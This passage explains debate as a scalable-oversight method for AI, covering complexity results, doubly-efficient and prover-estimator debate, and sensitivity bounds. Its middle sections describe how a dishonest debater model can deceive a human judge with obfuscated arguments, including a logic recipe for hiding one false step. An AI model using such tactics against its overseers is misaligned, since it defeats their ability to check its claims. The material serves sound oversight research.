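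In theory, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE and probably much more. NEXP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check in exponential time, so the witness may be exponentially long. Without cross-examination, a debater could describe such a witness only vaguely and change the details during the debate. With it, her copies have to answer consistently about any piece of the witness, so she is in effect committed to all of it from the start, although the judge sees only a few pieces.

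The argument assumes that the honest debater can predict how the copies will answer, which is plausible if both debaters are instances of the same model. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination also helped in practice, but acknowledged that a sufficiently evasive debater might still get around it.

### A debate that the honest side can afford

The PSPACE and NEXP results are of little use to a real model if the honest debater needs 10⁴⁵ steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater does only a polynomial amount of work and the judge does far less. The honest debater must win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

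*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later account of the protocol, gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gave himself enormous power by placing a few key phrases in laws he drafted. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. To catch similar phrases in a law written by a language model, expert lawyers might have to read every word, which would be far too expensive to do for each training example. In a debate, an opponent as skilled in law as the drafter would look for the phrases instead.

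The method starts with instructions in ordinary language. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final-exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run a specified statistical analysis. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgement, so the debaters predict what a person would say.

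If carrying out the instructions takes T steps, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice writes out a transcript of all T steps and the answer they lead to, including her predictions of human answers.
2. Bob carries out the same instructions and points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, puts at most one question to a person, and decides for Alice if the step is right and for Bob if it is wrong.

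If Alice's answer is wrong, an honest Bob can always win. He compares her transcript with his own and points to the first entry where they differ. Every entry before it is correct, so her entry can't follow from them, and the judge can see this from the few entries involved. If Alice followed the instructions, every step is correct and Bob loses whichever one he picks.

The honest side's work grows in proportion to T log T. The factor of T comes from carrying out the instructions once, and the logarithm comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript. For a million steps, T log₂ T is about 20 million. The judge still needs at most one human answer, even for a billion steps. Irving and colleagues hypothesized that a liar can't win by doing more computation than the honest side, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proved it in this setting.

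The method also works when nobody has written the instructions in advance. Alice then proposes a plan with a step-by-step justification, and the debate covers the plan, the justification and the execution. A person must still be able, in principle, to check the whole transcript by judging every step.

That condition is demanding because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a model may reach its answer by a short route that people can't follow, while the version they could check is vastly longer. If the model needs a million steps and the human-readable version needs the square of that, Alice would have to write out a trillion. The debaters could expand only the steps in dispute, but then both may be unable to find the flaw.

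The protocol also changes Bob's role after training. During training, people answer the disputed questions, and their answers decide which model earns the reward. For deployment, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without human feedback and trusting Alice's output unless Bob objects, so the user's only check is Bob's search for errors.

### When people give different answers

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, and the same person may answer differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also give a version that treats each human answer as random. In it, Alice states a probability, such as 0.75, that a person would call the study flawed, instead of predicting "yes" or "no".

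The debaters then turn that probability into an answer that neither of them can rig. Each chooses a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is 0.75 or less, Alice records "yes", and otherwise she records "no". As long as one debater really chooses at random, the resulting number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

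Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to many people and compares the fraction who say "yes" with Alice's figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the number of human answers as constant, provided that the final result isn't too sensitive to small changes in human judgement. "Constant" means that the number doesn't grow with T. The original paper gives it as

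r = 192 d² ln 100, where d is 150K rounded up to a whole number.

K measures the sensitivity. If every human probability moves by at most one percentage point, the chance that the procedure ends in "yes" must move by less than K points. K is about 1 for a procedure that asks one question and repeats the answer. With K = 1, d is 150, so

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge would need about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. At one answer a minute, without a break, collecting them would take nearly 38 years. The number is so large because the judge rejects Alice's probability if it differs from the sample by 1/600 or more. In the caffeine example, the proportion of people calling the study flawed would have to fall within about 0.17 percentage points of 75 per cent.

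A researcher who carried out the instructions directly with real people would ask them at most T questions, so the debate saves human effort only when T is greater than about 20 million. The debate is also slightly less reliable, since the paper guarantees a correct verdict at least 60 per cent of the time, while one direct run is right at least two-thirds of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict would make it more reliable but would require still more answers.

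The proof's figure of 20 million answers is higher than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard sampling bound, gives the same accuracy at this step with about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem in Lean with different constants, and they advise readers to trust those over the printed ones. But the number of answers grows with the square of K, so a sensitive procedure soon needs too many to be practical. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are. If the chance that a person approves each clause falls from 100 per cent to 99.9 per cent, the chance that all 1,000 pass falls to about 37 per cent. K must then be more than 630, and the formula gives about 8 trillion answers.

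K can in general grow as fast as T, but the method reduces the number of human answers needed for long procedures only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. It therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many judgements, none of which matters much alone, than for contracts in which a single clause can be ruinous.

### How much of the debate a judge must read

A transcript of a million steps is too long for a person to read, so it matters how much of it the judge has to look at. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this the debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that the judge must read to reach the right verdict.

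They treat the task as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of one gate that he says she got wrong. The judge reads that number, then the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. With a million gates, that is 23 bits, 20 for Bob's number and three for the check.

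No judge can do much better. If each bit a judge reads determines where she looks next, every extra bit roughly doubles the number of places she could reach. With 10 bits she could reach about a thousand places, and with 20 bits about a million. If every bit of an n-bit question can affect the answer, she must be able to reach all n of them, so she must read at least log₂ n bits. Choosing places at random saves her at most about three bits.

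The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. After a long debate, Alice writes out every step by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that step instead of reading the debate. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with log n for every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint of polynomial length for each question length.

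They prove that a question of a million bits needs at least 20 queries when all the bits matter. Their upper bound rises with the size of the circuit, and for a circuit with a trillion gates it is 43. That is still remarkably small, but these theorems don't quite support their conclusion that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge's reasoning is a known circuit. Without a known circuit, Alice couldn't write out the judge's steps. The paper leaves open how many bits a judge would need if human judgement is instead modelled as an oracle, whose steps are unknown. Checking even one bit can also take a long time. A lawyer could read the entry "this clause is fair" in a moment but might need a day to decide whether it is true.

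### Proofs without an opponent

Debate needs an opponent about as capable as the first model, and one of the two has to be honest. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this, so they ask what a judge can learn from a single model when the computation includes questions to an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover method works for every such computation. If the result depends on thousands of human answers and any one wrong answer would change it, the judge has to check every answer.

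Chen and colleagues therefore look for special cases. Their main one is a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The model first lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the list, which under standard cryptographic assumptions prevents the model from changing an entry later. It then gives a cryptographic proof that the computation produces the claimed result if the listed answers are right. Finally, the judge picks entries at random and asks the oracle those questions.

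Suppose the result stays the same as long as at most 1 per cent of the answers in the list are wrong. The protocol has the judge check 2/ε answers, which is 200 when ε is 1 per cent. If more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, the chance that 200 checks find no error is below 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With 1,400 checks, it is less than one in a million. These limits are the same whether the list has ten thousand answers or ten billion.

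Robustness is a strong condition. If 700 out of 1,000 people call a study sound, the majority verdict survives nearly 200 wrong answers, but if only 501 do, one wrong answer can change it. The theorem requires the computation to be robust on every input, including those where the vote is nearly even.

Chen and colleagues expect that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, can make many tasks robust. This doesn't help with the contract, which is one of their motivating examples. Suppose 100 people judge each of its 1,000 clauses, and everyone agrees that one clause is unacceptable. Reversing 51 of the 100 answers about that clause would make the contract look acceptable. The result can therefore withstand errors in only 50 of the 100,000 answers, or 0.05 per cent, and the judge would have to check 4,000 answers. Asking one person about each clause would take only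 1,000 questions.

In their other special case, the oracle is itself a polynomial of low degree, so the judge can use the kind of algebra Shamir used and needs only one query, at a random point. Human judgement doesn't fit this description, but Chen and colleagues note that any database can be extended to a polynomial. However, the value of the extended database at a random point generally depends on every entry, so somebody the judge trusts must have computed that value from the whole database.

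Both methods also require a description of the computation the model is supposed to carry out. Nobody has such a description for designing a good economic policy, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single-prover method could work without one. They haven't yet tested their protocols on real oversight tasks or established which of those tasks are robust.

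## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In the debates of the previous section, Bob wins by attacking a false sub-claim. When Alice splits her count of primes in two, for example, he has to know which half is wrong. If he can't tell, he may attack the true half and lose, even though he is certain that her total is false. Debate moves the job of finding the flaw from the judge to the honest debater, who may be unable to do it.

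### A factor that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that 5,429 is prime. Bob can show that she is wrong without knowing any of its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1 whenever N is an odd prime. Dividing 2⁵⁴²⁸ by 5,429 leaves a remainder of 1,723, so 5,429 isn't prime. A computer can calculate this remainder in about a dozen squarings and a few doublings, but Bob doesn't learn the factors from the result.

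Alice defends her claim that 5,429 is prime by going through the possible factors. If it weren't prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, about 73.7. She divides the candidates into four intervals, 2–19, 20–37, 38–55 and 56–73, and says that none of them contains a factor. She is right about the first three. If Bob attacks the last one, Alice has to divide it into smaller intervals, and a few rounds later the judge can check that 61 divides 5,429 exactly. If he attacks any of the others, everything Alice says from then on is true and she wins.

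Bob can try all the candidates for a number this small. For the product of two secret 300-digit primes, Fermat's test is still fast, but he has no practical way to find a factor. If he guesses at each round, his chance of ending up at the factor is less than one in 10²⁹⁰. Alice can make the same argument even if she knows no more about the factors than Bob does, whereas in the earlier example of the secret primes she had a witness and could withhold it.

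In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. They point out that Bob's case also has steps, since he has to prove that his test works and that he applied it properly. Alice can therefore make the same complaint about his case that he makes about hers, that one of the steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which. A judge who examined one step from each side would very probably find both correct.

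They don't think this particular example would defeat a debate. Bob could probably persuade the judge that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so that Alice's failure to find one counts against her. The real difficulty comes with arguments where he can't do that. Barnes and Christiano's conditions for an obfuscated argument are that:

- a small number of wrong steps make the argument invalid;
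- the argument is too large for any simple search to be likely to find one of them;
- both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the wrong steps are.

For the judge to be stuck, there must also be honest arguments that she can't tell apart from the flawed ones, and the honest debater must be unable to convince her that his opponent would have found any flaw.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the error 98 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, she must check 950 steps, and a judge who can check that many has little need for a debate.

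### How to hide one false step

Factoring isn't essential to the trick. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim, F. Alice picks a statement, A, that neither debater can settle, and makes two claims:

- A is true;
- if A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so exactly one of Alice's claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. Bob knows that one of them is false but can only guess which.

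She then defends each claim in the same way. To defend A, she picks another unsettled statement, B, and makes two claims, that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. When A is true, both claims are true. When A is false, exactly one is false, and B determines which. Every round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so after ten rounds Bob has to find one false claim among 1,024.

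Nobody argues like this in ordinary language, but a debater could use a looser version. Alice looks for a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and is probably true if her answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

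It isn't clear how widely this works. In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reader observed that Alice has to spread the possibility of error thinly over many claims, which is easy with factors but may often be hard, and known to be hard. The reply was that weak versions are common, for instance when Alice offers the best solution she has found and knows that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can usually win those by working longer. Factoring is different because a search that falls short of the factor yields nothing.

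### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano met this problem in the physics debates described earlier. By then they had dealt with several other tricks, including the ambiguous wording that cross-examination was meant to stop. They wanted judges who reasoned well but found the physics hard, so they required full marks on a short critical-reasoning test and at least one wrong answer to an easy physics question. Even so, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these arguments, nobody could easily tell which half contained the mistake.

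The honest arguments looked much the same. Some already had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument was filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement on the final claims was over whether a claim was roughly 100 per cent or 96 per cent likely to be true. A judge who wasn't a physicist would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim about physics to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

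This is good evidence that skilled people can build such arguments, but much weaker evidence about how often they would arise elsewhere. Barnes told a reader that the group had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was also less clear how useful the trick was in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater there has many other ways to cause confusion.

One reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate has the same restriction. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the questions a judge can settle this way are those in MA, a close relative of NP in which a fast, randomized judge checks a single witness. The method does not extend to PSPACE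 and NEXP, the classes that made debate look powerful.

### Debaters who know more than the judge

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* formalizes the problem using two oracles: a human oracle, which represents the judge, and a debater oracle, which represents what the debaters know. Both can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". The debater oracle agrees with the human oracle whenever the latter answers "yes" or "no", and it also answers questions on which the human oracle returns "unknown". The model assumes that a program can replace each question to the debater oracle with a long series of steps that a person could judge.

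Suppose Alice's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, each of which relies on the debater oracle, and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one, so the full argument written for a human has a million steps. A recursive debate seems to avoid writing most of them. Alice writes her 1,000 steps and Bob picks one he says is wrong. She expands only that step into 1,000 smaller ones, he picks one of those, and the judge checks it. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million, and the reduction would be larger with more levels.

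This no longer works if the debater oracle can return "unknown". Suppose it does so on all 1,000 steps. Alice can still write "yes" or "no" beside each step and get just one wrong. Neither she nor Bob knows which one, so Bob must expand all 1,000 to be sure of refuting her, which again takes the full million steps. In the primality debate, each claim that an interval contains no factor is a step of this kind.

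### Planted test questions

Part of Alice's lie in that debate is her claim to know things she doesn't. One proposed remedy is for Bob to test her on similar questions whose answers he already knows. In the primality debate, he secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a given interval contains a factor of the product. If the copy answers wrongly, Bob can continue the debate on that question and win, because he knows the factors.

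This works only if Bob can make a question together with its answer and if Alice cannot tell his planted questions from the ones that come up in the debate.

A cryptographic hash function can make it infeasible for Bob to plant a question. It turns any input into a short string that looks random, and nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output except by trying huge numbers of inputs. Suppose the question is whether a given string can be paired with a second string so that the two together hash to all zeros. To plant such a question, Bob would have to find a pair that hashes to all zeros, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

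A small change to the question makes planting easy. If the question also specifies the target output, Bob can fit the question to an answer he already has. He chooses both strings at random, hashes them, and makes the result the target. Anyone who hasn't seen the second string can't tell this target from a random one. The same approach works for satisfiability, since Bob can pick an assignment first and then place the "not" signs so that every clause is true.

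Nobody has found a good general rule for when this is possible. One candidate would require every kind of check in the debate to appear as often as its opposite. Bob could then choose a question and an answer at random, and if the answer failed the check, he could use the opposite check instead. But this requirement is far too demanding for the debaters. For example, it is easy to find a path through a network that is shorter than a given length, but there is no known fast method for finding a longer one that visits no point twice. Alice might be able to answer the questions that matter and still be unable to answer ones like this.

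A reader raised a more basic objection, that the fresh copy can answer "I don't know". To hold that against Alice, the judge would need some assurance that the planted question was about as hard as the real ones. The reply conceded that nobody knew how to state such an assumption usefully, and mentioned that a different protocol with better properties was on its way.

### Making the prover find the error

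That protocol is prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed so that Bob never has to point to a flaw. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to find the error in his estimates. The debate has d levels and goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward if a random "yes" or "no", drawn with that probability, matches her answer.
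2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one of those combinations at random and works out whether it would make the claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
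5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses by comparison with that verdict instead.

Bob's payoff is always the opposite of Alice's, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor from each level to the next.

Suppose Alice claims that a large composite number is prime. Bob runs a fast test and gives her claim a probability of zero. Alice then names four intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob replies that exactly one does, and that each is equally likely to be the one. His reply gives each of her four claims a 75 per cent chance of being true, and it agrees with his first estimate because the four claims can't all be true.

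Alice now has to pick an interval and say which way Bob is wrong. If she picks blindly and calls 75 per cent too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 once in four:

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Calling it too high also gives zero on average. Alice could average more than zero only if she knew which interval held the factor. So when neither debater can find the flaw, a false argument gains her nothing.

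But Bob can use the same move against a true argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs all 99 of her sub-claims, and all 99 are true. A dishonest Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one sub-claim is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. His estimates are consistent, and on each sub-claim he is wrong by only about one percentage point. Alice knows that he is lying but can point only to tiny errors.

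Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win, but only for stable arguments. Suppose each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is then at most ρε, however the errors are linked. When all 99 sub-claims have to hold, ρ is 99. The original preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

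The guarantee compares average rewards. If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her arguments are stable, her expected reward on a question is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. If she answers only 90 per cent of questions correctly, then against the right Bob she will average at most 0.9/256, plus an error term that shrinks as Bob does more computation. This upper limit holds even if her arguments are unstable, so instability can make her lose when she deserved to win, but it can't make lying worthwhile. The guarantee applies only to the average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong answer on any one of them.

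The method is practical only if each claim breaks into a handful of parts, because the size of Bob's strategy in the proof includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. With 99 sub-claims, this factor is about 10⁸⁹. The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. It builds him by starting with uniform probabilities and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy.

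The argument also works only if Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two are supposed to have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob had no defence against.

### Sampling instead of finding

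A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes several of these restrictions. It lets Bob choose sub-claims at random and reject any argument in which random choice would work badly.

They measure this with fractional block sensitivity, which captures how easily a few well-hidden wrong sub-claims can overturn a conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight over all the sub-claims. It equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable.

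Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. A majority is 50, so at least 17 of her 66 would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. If each of the 66 has a weight of 1/17, any 17 of them have a combined weight of 1, and all 66 have a total weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says only 50 do, one error is enough to overturn the claim, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If the claim requires all 99 papers to be correct and support it, the total is 99.

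The debate has an agreed limit on sensitivity, ρ, and at each level the debaters do the following:

1. Alice divides the current claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. She loses at once if her answers don't add up to what she has claimed.
2. Bob works out the fractional block sensitivity of her argument. If it is greater than ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with heavier ones more likely in proportion to their weight, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

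At the bottom, a person answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1, while all her sub-claims together have a weight of at most ρ. Bob picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ, so after d levels he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a claim that the judge will reject. He only needs to understand how the sub-claims combine, and doesn't need to know which are wrong or even be able to answer them. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every sub-claim and keep each step below the limit.

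With three levels, 99 sub-claims at each step and a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 at each step, since 65 would give a sensitivity of 65/16, just over the limit. Each run catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64, so the chance of missing it in 191 independent runs is at most (63/64)¹⁹¹, just under 5 per cent. The judge answers one question per run, so she answers 191 questions instead of the 970,299 needed to check every claim at the bottom. If all 99 sub-claims have to hold at each step, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls to 1 in 99³ per run, or about 1 in 970,000. The same 95 per cent confidence would then take about 2.9 million runs, more than checking every claim once.

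Li and colleagues also give a better kind of guarantee. It holds for each question rather than on average over many, whatever strategy Alice uses. Honesty is each debater's best strategy no matter what the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. This should make training more stable, though the paper reports no training experiments.

The calculation treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. If a real judge wrongly ruled against a true claim 1 time in 100, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 191 runs about 85 per cent of the time. The judge could allow for a few losses, but she would then need many more runs to tell a loss rate of 1 per cent from one of about 2.5 per cent.

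### A limit on every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose an argument has d levels, every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, all the questions at the bottom are different, and the only way to learn a person's verdict is to ask for it. Then any method whose probability of error is at most e, with e below one half, must ask at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5 per cent chance of error, the minimum is 58 questions, compared with 191 for the protocol. If all 99 sub-claims must hold at each step, the minimum is about 873,000.

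The limit applies even when the judge can see the whole argument, has an honest Bob to help her and can talk to Alice as much as she likes. It counts Bob's questions as well as hers. The limit exists because any plan for choosing questions will neglect some parts of the argument, and in a sensitive argument a few errors there are enough to overturn the conclusion.

The limit depends mostly on the assumption that human judgement is a black box. Under that assumption, every checking method has some placement of errors that defeats it, but real errors may not be placed that way. A mathematician reading a doubtful proof usually has a good idea of where such proofs go wrong, and checks there rather than at random. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement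 in the way Shamir's algebra requires.

### Long proofs and pooled evidence

How much these protocols can do therefore depends on how many real arguments are stable. A long proof isn't stable, because if it has 1,000 steps and all of them are needed, its sensitivity is 1,000. Alice can't lower that by dividing the proof into halves, then quarters, and so on. Each division has a sensitivity of only 2, but she needs ten levels of them, and the sensitivities multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

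Conclusions that pool many pieces of uncertain evidence do much better, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in much of empirical science and law. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence behind them. The proof uses majority votes, as John von Neumann did to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But somebody has to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge given just three pieces of evidence could tell.

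Many arguments combine the two forms. The vote among 99 papers is stable, but an individual paper may be right only if its data, measurements and statistics are all sound. If each paper depends on ten such conditions, that level of the argument has a sensitivity of 10. Bob's guaranteed chance of reaching a false claim then falls from about one in four to about one in 39.

Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should change many people's minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano started with. A judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought the result should significantly shift the views of most people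 who knew about the problem.

Barnes's objection seems right for the tasks where oversight matters most. A program is secure only if every part of it is, and a law is safe to pass only if no clause gives its drafter secret powers. A single hidden flaw would make either one unsafe, so these arguments are about as sensitive as an argument can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could supply enough tests that her code would probably work even if some of them proved little. That may be reasonable for ordinary bugs but is much less convincing for a flaw someone designed to pass the tests. For mathematics, they suggest that debaters use Lean for the delicate sub-claims and debate only the rest.

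The position could be better than this in two ways. First, honest debaters may usually be able to find a stable argument if they look for one. Barnes thinks it plausible that the honest debaters in the physics debates used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thinks it plausible that her recipe for building obfuscated arguments fails for many claims. She expects some exceptions, though, such as knowledge that a model has learned from a great many examples and cannot set out as an argument.

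Second, a judge might learn to recognise when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. If they understand a subject well enough to go straight to the faulty part of any argument about it, their failure to find a fault is good evidence that the argument is sound, even when it is long and every step matters. Debaters can do this with a proof about a primality test, but not with a list of intervals said to contain no factors. No protocol yet distinguishes between these two kinds of argument.

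Pfau proposed an experiment on how often stable arguments can be found. Two debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem. They can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could describe a different, valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a case.

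## Where the premises of a debate come from

The protocols in the last two sections all end with a person answering a question, and her answers are the standard of truth in the proofs. A debate has to end this way because nobody can break a claim down forever. It stops at premises, claims that the judge must accept or reject directly. An honest debater who finds every flaw can still lose if the judge can't tell which of two premises is true.

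Christiano has used translation from Klingon, the language of an alien people in *Star Trek*, to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose two language models have read a great deal of Klingon and English, but no text exists in both languages and nobody speaks both. Alice claims that "qapla" means a great success, and Bob claims to a judge who reads only English that it means a minor one. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication* develops a mathematical account of this kind of translation for animals such as whales.

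### Four kinds of premise

The premises in a debate about Klingon could be of four kinds:

- **Things the judge already knows.** She speaks English, so she can tell whether "a minor success" is a natural way to describe winning a war.
- **Things she can check when somebody shows her the evidence.** If Alice says that "qapla" occurs 40 times in a certain chronicle, the judge can count the occurrences without understanding any of them, as long as the chronicle is genuine.
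- **Value judgements.** A translator may have to choose between keeping an insult and softening it. Reading more Klingon won't settle which is better, so the judge, or the people she acts for, must decide.
- **Regularities that a model has learned from more data than she can read.** The models may have a strong sense that "qapla" suggests a great success, which they acquired from faint patterns across a huge number of sentences.

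The judge can check known facts and visible evidence. She makes value judgements on her own authority rather than by checking, but they often depend on learned regularities. For example, she can't sensibly decide whether to soften an insult until somebody tells her how offensive it is in Klingon.

### Why learned regularities are hard to debate

Alice could try to support her reading by quoting sentences that contain "qapla", but each is weak evidence. Suppose the occurrences are independent and each favours "great" over "minor" by odds of only 1.01 to 1. After 1,000 of them, the combined odds are about 21,000 to 1. But a judge who looks at 20 gets odds of about 1.2 to 1, even if she weighs each one perfectly.

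She can't weigh them perfectly, because she doesn't understand the other words in the sentences either. To interpret one use of "qapla", the debaters must first agree on the meaning of everything around it, and that may be no easier than settling the original dispute. Breaking the claim down therefore doesn't reliably lead to simpler claims.

Alice may not even be able to find the evidence. A person who speaks Spanish and English well can translate a word without remembering where she learned it. A model may likewise translate correctly but have no record of the sentences it learned from. Both debaters may therefore know the right answer and have no evidence to give the judge, whereas in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows where the flaw is.

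For Spanish, the judge could hire a bilingual expert. Hiring an expert works for most of what language models know today, because they learned it from people. It won't work for something that a model has discovered through its own experiments and that no person knows.

A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* thought that even with translation, it might be pretty hard to build a lie that didn't soon contradict itself. That seems right for gross mistranslations. If Bob claimed that "qapla" meant "spoon", many sentences would become nonsense. But "a great success" and "a minor success" both make sense almost everywhere, so Bob could defend the wrong one for a long time without contradicting himself.

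### The reply from the extended Church–Turing thesis

According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies this to oversight. Human judgement and whatever the model does are both computations, so if the thesis holds, all of the model's reasoning must have a version that a human can check, and that version is longer by at most a polynomial factor.

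The same article responds that, as described earlier, the human-checkable version may be far too long to write out. It could be roughly as long as the model's training set. If that is a trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to finish. Expanding only the disputed parts would bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

A language model computes its output through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and a person can check any one of them. This calculation is one human-checkable version of the model's reasoning, and doubly-efficient debate could settle a dispute about all of it by having the judge check a single step. But she would then know only that this network, given this sentence, produces the words "a great success", not whether the network is right about Klingon. The Church–Turing reply guarantees that she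 can follow the calculation, but it gives her no reason to trust what the network learned.

### How much the judge has to understand

The judge may not need the full expansion. One critic of debate imagined a time traveller trying to convince a person in 1800 that he had played the video game Fortnite that day. The traveller would first have to explain electricity, computers and the internet, and the critic doubted that the person could follow all this in a reasonable time, or perhaps at all.

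Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the judge only has to find the claim about electricity more plausible than the opponent's counterclaim, without fully understanding electricity. Since a debate follows one path through the tree of arguments, she has to do this only for the points the debaters contest. Shah also argued that a judge above some threshold of general reasoning ability could in principle understand any concept through debate.

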